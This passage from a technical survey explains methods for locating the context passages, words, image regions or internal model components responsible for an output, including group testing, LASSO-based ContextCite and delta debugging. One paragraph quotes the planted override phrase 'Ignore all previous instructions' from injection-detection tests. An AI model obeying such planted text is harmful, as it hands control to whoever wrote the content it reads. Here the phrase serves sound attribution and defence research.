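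A simple way to build the pools is to put each feature in each pool at random with probability about 1/k, such as 1/3 for k = 2. A query clears a given irrelevant passage if the pool contains that passage and neither of the two responsible ones, which happens with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. The chance that T queries all fail to clear it is (23/27)^T. Multiplying this by 62, the number of irrelevant passages, gives an upper limit on the chance that COMP makes any mistake. Getting the limit below 5% takes 45 queries for 64 passages, 59 for 640 sentences and 78 for 12,800 words.

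For whole passages, this design saves few queries compared with 64 single removals. For words it saves far more. Halving would need at most 31 queries for words but would have to run them one after another, so it is better for an investigator who is short of money, while the pooled design is better for one who is short of time.

DD can outperform COMP using the same pools. For 10 responsible features among 500, the formulas for large n give about 169 tests for COMP and 106 for DD, while the counting bound is 68. DD also clearly outperformed COMP in simulations of that size by Aldridge and colleagues. Both methods improved when every feature went into nearly the same number of pools, because random inclusion leaves some features with too few tests.

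These designs have a small chance of failing. A fixed design guaranteed to succeed for every possible set of k features needs many more tests, because the number grows roughly with k² instead of k. The investigator also needs a rough estimate of k, but only a rough one, to choose the pool size. If k is twice the estimate, COMP needs about 36% more tests than it would with the right pool size.

### When results are noisy

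In halving, a single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each run is wrong 10% of the time, all 15 results on the bridge question are right only 21% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 88%.

COMP can recover when the answer breaks by accident, because other queries can still clear the irrelevant passages in that pool. But if the answer survives by accident when passage 12 is missing, COMP clears passage 12 for good. A more tolerant version clears a passage only when enough of its pools leave the answer intact.

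A third approach is to keep a probability for every candidate set and update it after each query. The investigator needs to know the test's *sensitivity*, the chance that a pool with a responsible feature tests positive, and its *specificity*, the chance that a pool without one tests negative. Suppose both are 0.9 and a pool has a 0.5 chance of containing a responsible passage. One positive result raises that chance to 0.9, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.988. For the bridge question, the investigator could directly update the probabilities of all 2,081 sets of at most two passages, and choose each new pool to reveal as much as possible about which set is right.

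*Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing* (Hellsten, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to functions with many numeric inputs, where each evaluation takes a lot of time or other resources. The method starts from a default point, changes a group of inputs together and measures how far the output moves. With n inputs there are 2^n candidate sets, too many to list, so the method tracks a weighted sample of them. It compares how likely each measurement would be under two bell curves, a narrow one for noise alone and a wide one for a group that contains an active input, rather than converting the measurement to a pass or a fail. A large change is then strong evidence of an active input, while an ambiguous one shifts the probabilities only slightly. The widths of the two curves are estimated from a first round of tests, which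 requires an upper limit on the number of active inputs. If the limit is too low, some real effects are counted as noise, which makes later effects harder to detect.

When queries can run in parallel, Hellsten and colleagues choose several informative groups at once. Each batch can still use the results of the previous one, so this is a compromise between halving and a fixed design.

### Removing pools and adding them

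So far the model has needed both passages. If either one is enough, removing a pool breaks the answer only when the pool contains both, so a pool whose removal leaves the answer intact may still contain one of them. The investigator can restore the rule by starting from an empty prompt and adding pools to it.

| | Removing a pool from the full prompt breaks the answer if it contains | Adding a pool to the empty prompt produces the answer if it contains |
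|---|---|---|
| Model needs both | 12 or 47 | both 12 and 47 |
| Either is enough | both 12 and 47 | 12 or 47 |

Pools of removed features obey the pooling rule when every cause is necessary, and pools of added features obey it when any single cause is sufficient. If the rule holds, all the methods above work for either removing or adding features. A pool of added features tests positive when the answer appears.

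Searching in the wrong direction can give a false result that looks conclusive. Suppose either passage 12 or passage 47 is enough to produce the answer, and the investigator runs a binary search by removing passages. Removing all 64 passages breaks the answer. Removing 1–32 leaves passage 47 in place, so the answer survives and the search moves to 33–64. Removing 33–48 leaves passage 12 in place, so the answer survives again and the search moves to 49–64. The same thing happens at every later step, and after seven queries the search identifies passage 64, which has nothing to do with the answer.

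One more query would expose the mistake, because removing passage 64 alone leaves the answer intact. The mistake can also show up earlier. If the answer stays intact when either 1–32 or 33–64 is removed, but not when both are, the pooling rule for removals must be false. This check works only if the two copies are in different halves. On some prompts pooling fails in both directions, such as the one in which passages 5 and 9 repeat the two-step chain of passages 12 and 47.

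In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) use the removal direction to find out why a program crashes intermittently. Their features are behaviours that occur in every failed run and in no successful one, such as two threads using the same variable at once. Each test suppresses a group of these behaviours, for instance by delaying one thread, and checks whether the program still crashes. In Npgsql, which connects applications to PostgreSQL databases, statistical analysis of the logs found 14 such behaviours, only three of which were causally related to the crash.

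Fariha and colleagues exclude cases where a crash has alternative causes, because suppressing only one of them would not stop the crash. When two faults cause a crash only in combination, they treat the pair as one feature. They also use the order of events, since a later behaviour can't have caused an earlier one. One intervention can therefore also show whether behaviours outside the pool are responsible. On six real applications, their method needed fewer interventions than ordinary group testing.

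### Searching an image by quarters

The opposite direction suits tasks such as finding infected cells in a picture, where one infected cell is enough for a positive result. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) bases a method called h-Shap on this assumption. h-Shap divides the image into quarters and runs the model on all 16 combinations of them, filling everything outside each combination with average pixel values from the training data. It uses the results to compute a Shapley value for each quarter. If the value is no higher than a threshold, h-Shap discards the quarter. Otherwise it divides the quarter again, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

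With n pixels and k relevant pieces at the end, this takes at most 16·k·log₄ n runs. For an image of about a million pixels, that is at most 160 runs per relevant piece if the search goes down to single pixels, whereas computing exact Shapley values directly would take 2^n runs. If one infected cell is enough, showing each quarter alone would identify the same quarters in four runs instead of 16. Teneggi and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, their scores equal the exact Shapley values and every relevant feature gets 1/k.

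Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three classifiers. The first detects a cross among coloured shapes in artificial images of 100 × 120 pixels, and the second detects a particular stage of the malaria parasite in blood smears of 1200 × 1600 pixels. Both were more than 99% accurate on test images. The third detects a green traffic light in street scenes and was about 95% accurate. They compared the regions that h-Shap selected with the known location of the object, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed pixels and extra ones. The comparison used 600 artificial images, 112 blood smears and 300 street scenes, all of which the classifier had correctly labelled positive.

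In all three experiments, h-Shap had higher F1 scores than the other methods based on Shapley values and was 10 to 100 times faster. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal gradients, was even faster but less accurate. The comparison assumes that the classifiers relied on the object and not on its surroundings. That is plausible for the artificial images, where each shape is independent of the others, but less certain for the street images.

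The method failed when the features were much smaller than the object. In the blood smears, one infected cell among many is sufficient, but a patch of 5 × 5 pixels shows too little of a cell for the model to recognise it, so the model needs several patches of that cell together. The size of the features can therefore determine which direction of testing works.

### Numeric outputs and known signs

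Statisticians developed related methods for computer simulations, which may have hundreds of numeric settings but only a few important ones. In *group screening*, which G. S. Watson described in 1961, the experimenter moves a group of settings from low to high together. If the output hardly changes, they drop the group; otherwise, they test its members separately, much as in Dorfman's scheme.

Unlike blood samples, numeric effects can cancel each other out. If one setting raises the output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, a group that contains both appears to have no effect. Group screening therefore assumes that the experimenter knows the sign of every effect in advance and can define each setting's "high" value as the one that raises the output. This is often reasonable for a simulation. In a queue model, for example, more staff should shorten the wait. The basic version also assumes that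 the effects add up without interacting.

*Sequential bifurcation*, developed by Bert Bettonvil and Jack Kleijnen in the 1990s, combines the same assumptions with halving. The experimenter puts the settings in a fixed order and measures y(j), the output when the first j are high and the rest are low. The total effect of settings j + 1 to m is then y(m) − y(j), so each split needs only one new run.

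Suppose the readout for the bridge question is a number, and that passage 12 raises it by 3, passage 47 raises it by 2 and the others have no effect. Let y(j) be the readout with only the first j passages kept, with y(0) = 0. Then y(64) = 5 and y(32) = 3, so the first half contributes 3 and the second half contributes 2. Repeatedly splitting the halves takes five more runs for each and shows that y(12) − y(11) = 3 and y(47) − y(46) = 2. The search finds both passages and the sizes of their effects in 13 runs, including the one for y(0).

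The assumptions are harder to justify for text. If passage 30 contains a misleading remark that lowers the readout by 3, it cancels passage 12's contribution. The first half then appears to contribute nothing, and the search discards it. Interactions between passages also cause errors. If the model needs both passage 12 and passage 47 and the readout is pass/fail, y(j) stays at 0 until passage 47 is added to passage 12, so the search attributes the whole effect to passage 47 and never finds passage 12.

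### Searching a model's internal activations

Pooling can also locate components inside a model. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which tests internal activations rather than parts of the input. Each feature is a single number in the output of an MLP layer, a block of the language model that processes each token position separately. MechaRule removes, or *ablates*, a feature by replacing its value with an average estimated from 256 prompts. In the arithmetic experiments, the prompts are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "a + b =", with numbers from 0 to 299.

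Sovrano and colleagues search for *agonists*, activations that change at least 20% of the model's answers to one of two sets of prompts when ablated alone. Each test ablates a group of activations and measures the share of answers that change from correct to wrong. The search repeatedly halves the groups and discards any whose effect is too small. They run a separate search for changes from wrong to correct.

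Each test uses at most 64 prompts per set, so a group could fall below 20% by chance. MechaRule therefore discards a group only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its effect is below 20% in both sets. With 64 prompts per set and the paper's settings, it discards a group if no more than six answers (9%) change in each set. If seven (11%) or more change in either set, the search continues, because the true share could still be 20%.

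This protects against sampling error but not against failures of the pooling rule. Sovrano and colleagues assume that a group containing an agonist still shows an effect of at least 20%. They use the term *overtopping* for the favourable pattern in which a few strong activations dominate the group. In one layer of the model Qwen2-7B, ablating 475 activations together reduced accuracy on correctly answered prompts to 1% or less. Ablating one half of the group left accuracy above 80%, while ablating the other half again reduced it to 1% or less. Ablating a single activation from that second half reduced accuracy to 3% in one set of prompts and zero in the other.

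To check the halving search, Sovrano and colleagues also ablated every candidate activation separately. The table gives the number of agonists the halving search found, out of all those found by individual ablation. "Strong" agonists are those that changed at least half the answers, and "cost" is the number of ablations in the halving search as a share of the number needed to test every candidate separately.

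| Model | Change in answers | All agonists | Strong agonists | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | correct to wrong | 120 of 160 | 48 of 48 | 1.96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | correct to wrong | 38 of 38 | 17 of 17 | 2.63% |
| GPT-J-6B | correct to wrong | 298 of 398 | 24 of 24 | 4.06% |
| Qwen2-7B | wrong to correct | 11 of 168 | 1 of 3 | 1.46% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | wrong to correct | 3 of 23 | 0 of 1 | 0.42% |
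| GPT-J-6B | wrong to correct | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 0.41% |

For changes from correct to wrong, the search found all 89 strong agonists and 77% of all agonists. For changes from wrong to correct, it found only 12% of all agonists, probably because ablating one activation sometimes corrects an error but ablating hundreds together rarely does. A large group can then show little effect even though it contains an agonist, and the search discards it. The search uses few tests in this direction partly because it discards groups too early.

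Sovrano and colleagues prove that, if every group containing an agonist shows a large enough effect, the search reaches all the agonists with a chosen overall probability. The proof requires the error rates of all the tests to add up to no more than a fixed total. This limit made the confidence intervals too wide to discard many groups, so the experiments used a 5% error rate for each test instead, and the guarantee doesn't cover the reported runs. The figures also don't count agonists the method missed before the search began. A faster attribution method had already narrowed the candidates (to 43,008 activations in the Qwen2-1.5B runs), and the exhaustive check covered only those.

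## Finding responsible features by sparse regression on random masks

A pass/fail result gives at most one bit. A numeric readout, such as the log-odds of "Porto", can give more because it also shows how far the output moved. If the passages' effects are additive, each query returns the sum of the contributions of the passages it keeps, and the investigator can work out the separate contributions from enough of these sums.

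Let zₜᵢ be 1 if query t keeps passage i and 0 if it removes it. The readout of query t is then

yₜ = b + the sum of wᵢzₜᵢ over all n features + eₜ,

where b is the value for the empty prompt, wᵢ is the *weight*, or contribution, of passage i, and eₜ is an error. With 64 passages there are 65 unknowns, so ordinary regression needs at least 65 queries, as many as removing passages one at a time. But if only k of the weights are nonzero, a number of queries on the order of k·log(n/k) can be enough. This is the central result of *compressed sensing*, a branch of signal processing that recovers sparse lists of numbers from a small number of sums.

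The investigator usually keeps each feature with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and can run all the queries at once. Random masks also work when features have effects of opposite sign, which can cause errors in group screening and sequential bifurcation. If passage 12 raises the readout by 3 and passage 30 lowers it by 3, about half of the masks keep only one of them, so the two effects don't always cancel.

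### Two passages among six

Suppose there are six passages and the empty prompt gives a readout of 0. Passage 2 contributes 3, passage 5 contributes 2, and the others contribute nothing. The investigator doesn't know this and runs four queries, each keeping half the passages.

| Query | Passages kept | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6 | 0 |

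Four equations can't determine six unknowns. The true weights are 0, 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0, but the weights 1, 2, 0, −1, 2 and 1 also reproduce all four readouts. The absolute values of the true weights add up to 5, while those of the alternative add up to 7. Every other solution also has a total above 5, so choosing the solution with the smallest total finds the right passages and their weights.

Minimising the total of the absolute values of the weights is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. Finding the solution with the fewest nonzero weights would mean trying every possible set of features, and there are more than 10²⁰ possible sets of 10 responsible features among 500.

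Real readouts contain errors, so no sparse list of weights will fit them perfectly. The usual solution is the LASSO, a form of regression that balances fit against the size of the weights. It chooses b and the weights to minimise

(1/2T) × the sum over the T queries of (yₜ − b − the sum of wᵢzₜᵢ)² + λ × the sum of |wᵢ|.

The first part penalises a poor fit and the second penalises large weights. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it sets many small weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features in the list. It also shrinks the remaining weights, so an investigator who needs accurate weights can run an ordinary regression on the selected features afterwards.

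### When the right weights are recoverable

Whether this works depends on the masks. If every mask treated passages 12 and 13 alike, no method could tell them apart. The *restricted isometry* condition rules out such cases, along with near misses. To state it, code a kept feature as +1 and a removed one as −1, and divide by √T. (This changes only b and the scale of the weights.) If A is the resulting table of masks, the condition is that, for every list of weights w with at most k nonzero entries,

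(1 − δ)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Aw‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖Aw‖² is the sum of the squared readouts they produce, and δ is a small number. In plain terms, a sparse list of substantial weights always produces substantial readouts.

The guarantee requires the condition to hold for lists with 2k nonzero weights, because the difference between two k-sparse lists can have that many. If δ is below 1, two different k-sparse lists can't produce the same readouts. If δ is below 1/3 and there is no noise, minimising the sum of the absolute values recovers every k-sparse list exactly, according to a result cited in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019). Random masks very probably satisfy the condition once the number of queries reaches some constant times k·log(n/k). The formula doesn't specify this constant, which matters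 in practice.

With noise, the promise is weaker. The error in the recovered weights is at most

C₁ε + C₂σₖ/√k,

where ε is a limit on the noise, σₖ is the total size of all the weights outside the k largest, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The method therefore tolerates many tiny effects alongside a few large ones. But the bound applies to the weights, not to the list of features. If passage 47 has a weight smaller than the error, the LASSO may drop it or rank an irrelevant passage above it.

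### ContextCite

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies this approach to a language model's context. The features are usually sentences. Each query deletes a random subset of them, half on average, and measures the probability p that the model assigns to its original response. ContextCite converts p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, unlike a probability, and fits the LASSO to them. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. For the question about Antarctica, whose context has 98 sentences, 32 queries were enough.

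An investigator can also trace a single statement within a longer response. The readout is then the probability of that statement given the question, the masked context and the part of the response before it. The same queries work for every statement, so tracing a second one takes almost no extra computation.

The evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a whole Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of news articles (CNN DailyMail). The responses came from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured two things:

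- *Top-k log-probability drop* is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the k sentences with the highest scores, for k = 1, 3 and 5.
- The *linear datamodeling score* tests whether the scores predict the effect of new random masks. For each mask it adds up the scores of the kept sentences, then computes the rank correlation between these totals and the measured probabilities.

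With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores and methods based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Using 64, 128 or 256 queries could improve it further. Leave-one-out is a demanding comparison at k = 1 because, by definition, it finds the sentence whose removal matters most.

The number of queries saved depends on the length of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that contexts in TyDi QA average 166 sentences and reach 872, so 32 queries is far fewer than one per sentence. The news articles averaged only 32 sentences, so 32 queries saved little. Sparsity also differed between tasks. For 95% of statements, at most 11 context sentences were relevant in news summarization and at most 6 in a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

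In tests with planted instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. An instruction that takes over the whole response is close to an ideal case for the method, because one feature has a very large effect. When the features were individual words in a reading-comprehension dataset, ContextCite still did at least as well as the other methods, but its scores predicted the effects of new masks less accurately than they did for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a statement depends on many words at once, or because words interact more strongly than sentences do.

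They also describe cases where the method can mislead. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so the method may find nothing in the context responsible for it. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for instance by making "he" refer to a different person.

Their main concern is that additivity may fail when many sentences repeat the same information. This matters in practice, since Yuan and colleagues later found that duplicated facts are common in long documents. The regression can still handle two copies. A quarter of random masks remove both, so on a pass/fail scale each copy gets a weight of 1/2, whereas leave-one-out gives each a weight of zero. With many copies, almost no mask removes them all, so the regression weights also shrink towards zero.

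### Training data and attention heads

Five years before ContextCite, Jia and colleagues used compressed sensing to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. They had noticed that in a sample of 1,000 handwritten digits, most examples contributed similar amounts and only a few stood out. Their method, *compressive permutation sampling*, adds examples to the training set in random orders, records how much each one changes the accuracy, and combines these changes into random sums. It then recovers each example's contribution from the sums.

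For a given error, the method needed fewer random orders than simple averaging did, though the advantage shrank as the number of orders grew. Each order still requires adding all N examples in turn, and the total is on the order of N·log log N evaluations. The method therefore needs at least one evaluation per example, whereas ContextCite can use fewer.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) achieve a larger reduction in evaluations when searching inside a model. Their features are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Large models have thousands of them. To find the heads needed for mathematics, they switch off random sets of heads, measure accuracy on 100 problems each time, and fit the LASSO. The heads with the most negative weights are those whose removal lowers accuracy most. The method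 was about as accurate as testing heads one at a time, with up to 50 times fewer evaluations.

Bair and colleagues also found that results were more stable when each head was switched off in roughly the same number of queries, much as balanced pools improved group testing. Switching off as few as five of the selected heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Performance was poor when the selected heads were kept but most of the others were switched off, so the selected heads were necessary but not sufficient for the task.

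### How much each query can reveal

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) extends group testing's counting argument to noisy numeric readouts by treating the search as communication over a noisy channel. The unknown set of features is the message, and each query transmits part of it.

The length of the message is the *entropy* of the set. If all sets of k features are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ (n choose k), which is 10.98 bits for two of 64 passages. When the effects add up and the noise follows a bell curve, a query supplies at most

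½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. The signal variance is how much the true sum varies across the possible sets, for a given mask.

Suppose the responsible passages have weights of 3 and 2 and each mask keeps half of the passages. The signal variance is then about 9/4 + 4/4 = 3.25. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a query supplies at most 1.04 bits, and the search needs at least 11 queries. If the standard deviation is 3, the maximum falls to 0.22 bits, and the search needs at least 50 queries.

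The *capacity* is the most information per query that any choice of masks can achieve. Karakaya and Ercetin adapt a result from communication theory, called a *strong converse*, to show what happens when a search requires more bits per query than the capacity. Its probability of error is then at least 1 − e^(−AT), where T is the number of queries and A is a positive constant, so the probability approaches 1 as T grows. More computing power doesn't help, because the readouts don't contain enough information. The limit applies to finding the exact set; finding one of the two passages may take less information.

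Below capacity, one can find the responsible features by fitting an ordinary regression to every possible set of k features and choosing the set with the smallest error. Karakaya and Ercetin compared this exhaustive search with the LASSO and ordinary regression in a simulation with 12 features, two of them responsible. The exhaustive search went abruptly from failing to succeeding close to the number of queries they had predicted. The LASSO needed more queries, and ordinary regression needed the most. Their predicted threshold is slightly optimistic because it counts information about the sizes of the weights as well as about which features matter. For instance, with only two random masks, about three in eight pairs of features can fit both readouts perfectly, whatever the readouts are.

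So there is a range of budgets in which the readouts identify the right set but the LASSO doesn't find it. In the six-passage example, suppose the responsible passages are 2 and 4, with weights of 3 and 2. The same four queries then return 3, 2, 3 and 2, and no other pair of passages fits. But weights of 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1 on the six passages fit as well, and their total is also 5, so minimising the total can't choose between the two solutions. When two of 64 passages are responsible, an investigator can find the right pair by fitting all 2,016 pairs, which takes little computing time and no extra queries. With ten responsible features among hundreds, there are too many sets to try.

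### Finer image segments

The same reasoning implies a limit on how finely an investigator can divide an image. With a fixed number of queries, dividing the image more finely increases the number of possible answers, while the available information stays roughly constant. Karakaya and Ercetin define a critical resolution, beyond which the entropy of the answer exceeds the information the queries can provide.

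If the number of responsible segments stayed the same, this limit would rarely matter. Choosing two segments out of 60 takes 10.8 bits, and choosing two out of 10,000 takes only 25.6. But an object covers more segments as they get smaller. An object that fills 5% of the picture covers 3 segments out of 60 or 500 out of 10,000, and the entropy rises from 15 bits to about 2,860. (Someone who knew that the segments formed a single region would need much less information.)

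To test the effect, Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more segments and tried to locate the face with 300 queries. The recovered map matched the face well when there were far fewer than 150 segments, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300. They used ridge regression, which doesn't exploit sparsity and would be expected to perform poorly once there are as many segments as queries, so this collapse doesn't locate the information limit. A second test, using the LASSO, is more relevant because accuracy fell sharply at about the point where the entropy exceeded the estimated information.

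Both tests used a simulated model that sums the brightness of the face and adds random noise. They therefore confirm the theory under its own assumptions but don't show where the limit lies for a real image classifier.

### Interactions are not random noise

In a real model, interactions between features cause part of the additive formula's error. Karakaya and Ercetin add this error to the random noise and model the total as normally distributed. They justify this as a worst case that gives a lower bound on capacity. A lower bound can show that a search can succeed, but proving that no search can succeed requires an upper bound. If the real capacity is higher than the calculated one, a search may work with fewer queries than the calculated minimum.

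A constructed example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is no random noise and the readout is 2.2 when passages 12 and 47 are both present, 1.8 when both are absent and 0 when only one is present. An investigator who knows these three values can compare the results with what each of the 2,016 possible pairs would produce, and twelve random masks that keep half the passages then identify the right pair more than 95% of the time. With such masks, the best additive formula gives each of the two passages a weight of 0.2 and is wrong by exactly 1 on every query, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors contain most of the evidence, and treating them as random noise leaves about 0.014 bits per query, so finding the pair would seem to take at least 770 queries.

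Karakaya and Ercetin also ran a simulation with interactions and no random noise, using fewer queries than features. As the interactions grew stronger, both the LASSO and ridge regression kept making errors. They attribute these errors to a lack of information. But they tested only methods that assume additivity, so the errors could equally mean that these methods failed to use information the queries contained. The impossibility result is sound when effects are additive and the noise is random. When features interact, it is safer to read the calculated minimum as a warning about additive methods such as the LASSO.

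### Testing the additive formula on new masks

Because interactions can't be dismissed as noise, an investigator needs to check whether the additive formula is good enough. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this with measurements inside a model. It uses the compressed sensing equation, y = Ax + w, where y holds the measurements, A lists the interventions, x holds their unknown effects and w is the error. But w depends on A, because each set of interventions also determines which interactions occur.

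The procedure starts with the simplest formula and tests it on masks not used to fit it. If the predictions are all too large or too small by the same factor, a few extra measurements are enough to correct the scale. If errors larger than the noise remain, the procedure adds terms for pairs of features and keeps them only if they repeatedly improve predictions on new masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend a similar check for ContextCite. For the bridge question, an investigator could run 40 masks, fit the weights on 32 and test the predictions on the other eight.

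Testing on new masks also exposes coincidences. Erramilli made an irrelevant component follow the same pattern as a responsible one in every mask used for fitting, so the two were indistinguishable. Sparse fitting followed by a test on independent masks suppressed the false candidate.

The simplest formula worked well in a small language model with 32 candidate components, where four components accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. A sparse method explained 93.5% of the variation on new masks using only twelve measurements, each of which changed several components. Ridge regression needed 32 measurements to do as well, as many as testing each component separately would take.

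Adding pairs made the regression much more accurate on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with "Bob". Earlier research had found one group of attention heads that promotes the right name and another that suppresses names the model is about to repeat. Removing the first group lowered Bob's lead over Alice by 0.304 on the model's internal scale, and removing the second raised it by 2.270. If the effects were additive, removing both would raise the lead by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136 because there was little left to suppress without the promoting heads. Adding one term for this interaction reduced the average error on new masks from 0.386 to 0.259.

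In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, Erramilli changed internal activations at eight layers and measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing a request. The additive formula explained 98.3% of the variation on new interventions. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers did not detectably improve it, although the data could not exclude a gain of up to about 5.7%. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine whether the additive formula is adequate. The GPT-2 prediction test used only one sentence template and the Qwen test measured only one type of output, so neither shows how often interactions matter in general.

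## Reducing an input to a minimal sufficient set

Pooled tests work when every cause is necessary or every cause is sufficient, and sparse regression is most reliable when effects add up. An investigator who only wants a shorter prompt that still produces "Porto" needs neither condition. They can search for a minimal sufficient set, which works whenever the value function is monotone, even if the prompt contains chains of evidence, duplicates or both. However, each search returns only one such set, which may leave out other passages that matter.

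### Trimming one passage at a time

The simplest method is an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1988. It starts with all 64 passages, removes passage 1 and runs the model. If the model still answers "Porto", the algorithm discards passage 1 for good. Otherwise it puts the passage back and never tests it again. It repeats this for passages 2 through 64. After 64 queries, the remaining passages are a minimal sufficient set.

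Trimming leaves discarded passages out, whereas leave-one-out scoring puts each passage back before removing the next. If either passage 12 or passage 47 is enough, trimming discards passage 12 because passage 47 is still there. It must then keep passage 47, so it returns {47}. Working backwards from passage 64 would return {12}.

Each passage needs only one test because of monotonicity. If removing passage 12 breaks the answer at some stage, removing it from any later, smaller set must also break the answer, since the model then has even fewer of the same passages.

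Blanc and colleagues proved that no *local search* can do much better. A local search starts from the full input and then tests only masks that differ by one feature from a mask it has already tested. After ten queries it has removed at most ten different features and has no information about the rest. It therefore needs a number of queries proportional to n, even if one feature is enough to determine the output, so a faster method has to remove many features at once.

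### Delta debugging

Software engineers face the same problem when a long input crashes a program and they want the shortest version that still crashes it. Their standard tool is *delta debugging*, which Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, apply to program inputs, code changes and executed statements. For the bridge question, the outcome to preserve is the answer "Porto" instead of a crash. The core algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

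1. Split the current set into two parts and test each part alone. If one of them preserves the outcome, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. If no part works alone, remove each part in turn and test what is left, which is called the part's *complement*. If a complement preserves the outcome, continue with it, divided into one part fewer (but at least two).
3. If no complement works either, double the number of parts and repeat.
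4. Stop when every part is a single feature and removing any one of them loses the outcome.

Suppose the model needs both passages 12 and 47. Neither 1–32 nor 33–64 is enough alone, so ddmin divides the passages into four parts of 16. None of these is enough alone either, but the model still gives the answer without 17–32, and then without 49–64 too. After ten queries, ddmin has removed half the passages. It reaches {12, 47} after 36 queries, provided it never runs the same mask twice.

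An investigator who assumes monotonicity can skip many of these. Once 1–32 has failed, all its subsets must fail too, so they don't need to be run. The same search then takes 16 queries.

In the best case, ddmin needs about log₂ n tests, or six for 64 passages. In the worst case, it needs n² + 3n tests, or 4,288, far more than trimming one passage at a time would take. According to Cleve and Zeller, the monotone shortcut makes the worst case linear in n, as long as every test gives a clear result.

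The final set is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single feature makes it fail. For a monotone function, a 1-minimal set is also minimal, because if any smaller subset passed, so would some set with only one feature removed. Without monotonicity, a 1-minimal set may contain unnecessary features. Suppose passages 30 and 31 each report that a clerk once swapped the birthplaces of the engineer and his brother. Two swaps cancel, so {12, 30, 31, 47} gives the right answer, but removing either report leaves a single swap and gives the wrong city. The set is 1-minimal, even though {12, 47} also gives the right answer.

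In one of Cleve and Zeller's examples, a new version of the debugger GDB had a fault that the old version did not. The 178,000 changed lines made up 8,721 separate edits. The main difficulty was that most subsets of the edits did not produce a working program, so nearly every test was unresolved. Delta debugging still found the single edit responsible in 470 tests. Grouping the edits by file and directory reduced this to 289 tests, and grouping them by function reduced it to 97. Masking a prompt word by word can also give unclear results.

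The method is much quicker when the parts are easy to separate. For example, when a test version of the Mozilla browser crashed while printing a web page, delta debugging reduced the page's 896 lines to one in 57 runs, and the 95 user actions to three in 39 runs.

### Prefix search

Gupta and Manoj use monotonicity more directly. They put the passages in a fixed order, and a *prefix* is the first s of them. Lengthening a prefix can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so prefixes start to pass at a single length, which a binary search can find.

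The investigator finds the shortest prefix of the passages that passes, keeps its last passage, and discards all the passages after it. If the kept passage doesn't pass alone, the investigator finds the shortest prefix of the earlier passages that passes when added to those already kept, and repeats the process until the kept passages pass on their own.

When the model needs both passages 12 and 47, the search goes like this.

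| Query | Passages kept | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | fails | the set is not empty |
| 2 | 1–32 | fails | prefixes start to pass somewhere in 33–64 |
| 3 | 1–48 | passes | in 33–48 |
| 4 | 1–40 | fails | in 41–48 |
| 5 | 1–44 | fails | in 45–48 |
| 6 | 1–46 | fails | in 47–48 |
| 7 | 1–47 | passes | keep passage 47, discard 48–64 |
| 8 | 47 | fails | the set needs something from 1–46 |
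| 9 | 1–23 and 47 | passes | the next passage is in 1–23 |
| 10 | 1–12 and 47 | passes | in 1–12 |
| 11 | 1–6 and 47 | fails | in 7–12 |
| 12 | 1–9 and 47 | fails | in 10–12 |
| 13 | 1–11 and 47 | fails | keep passage 12 |
| 14 | 12 and 47 | passes | stop |

The result is minimal because removing any one passage makes the set fail. The search kept passage 47 because passages 1–47 pass and passages 1–46 fail. Every passage it kept afterwards came from 1–46, so the final set without passage 47 is part of a set that failed, and by monotonicity it fails too. The same argument applies to each of the other passages. When the search added one, the earlier passages and those already kept failed without it, and that failing set contains the rest of the final set.

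The number of queries depends on the function's *certificate complexity*, C. Each possible mask has a smallest certificate for its output, whether pass or fail, and C is the size of the largest of these certificates. When the model needs both passages, it takes two kept passages to guarantee a pass and one missing passage to guarantee a fail, so C = 2.

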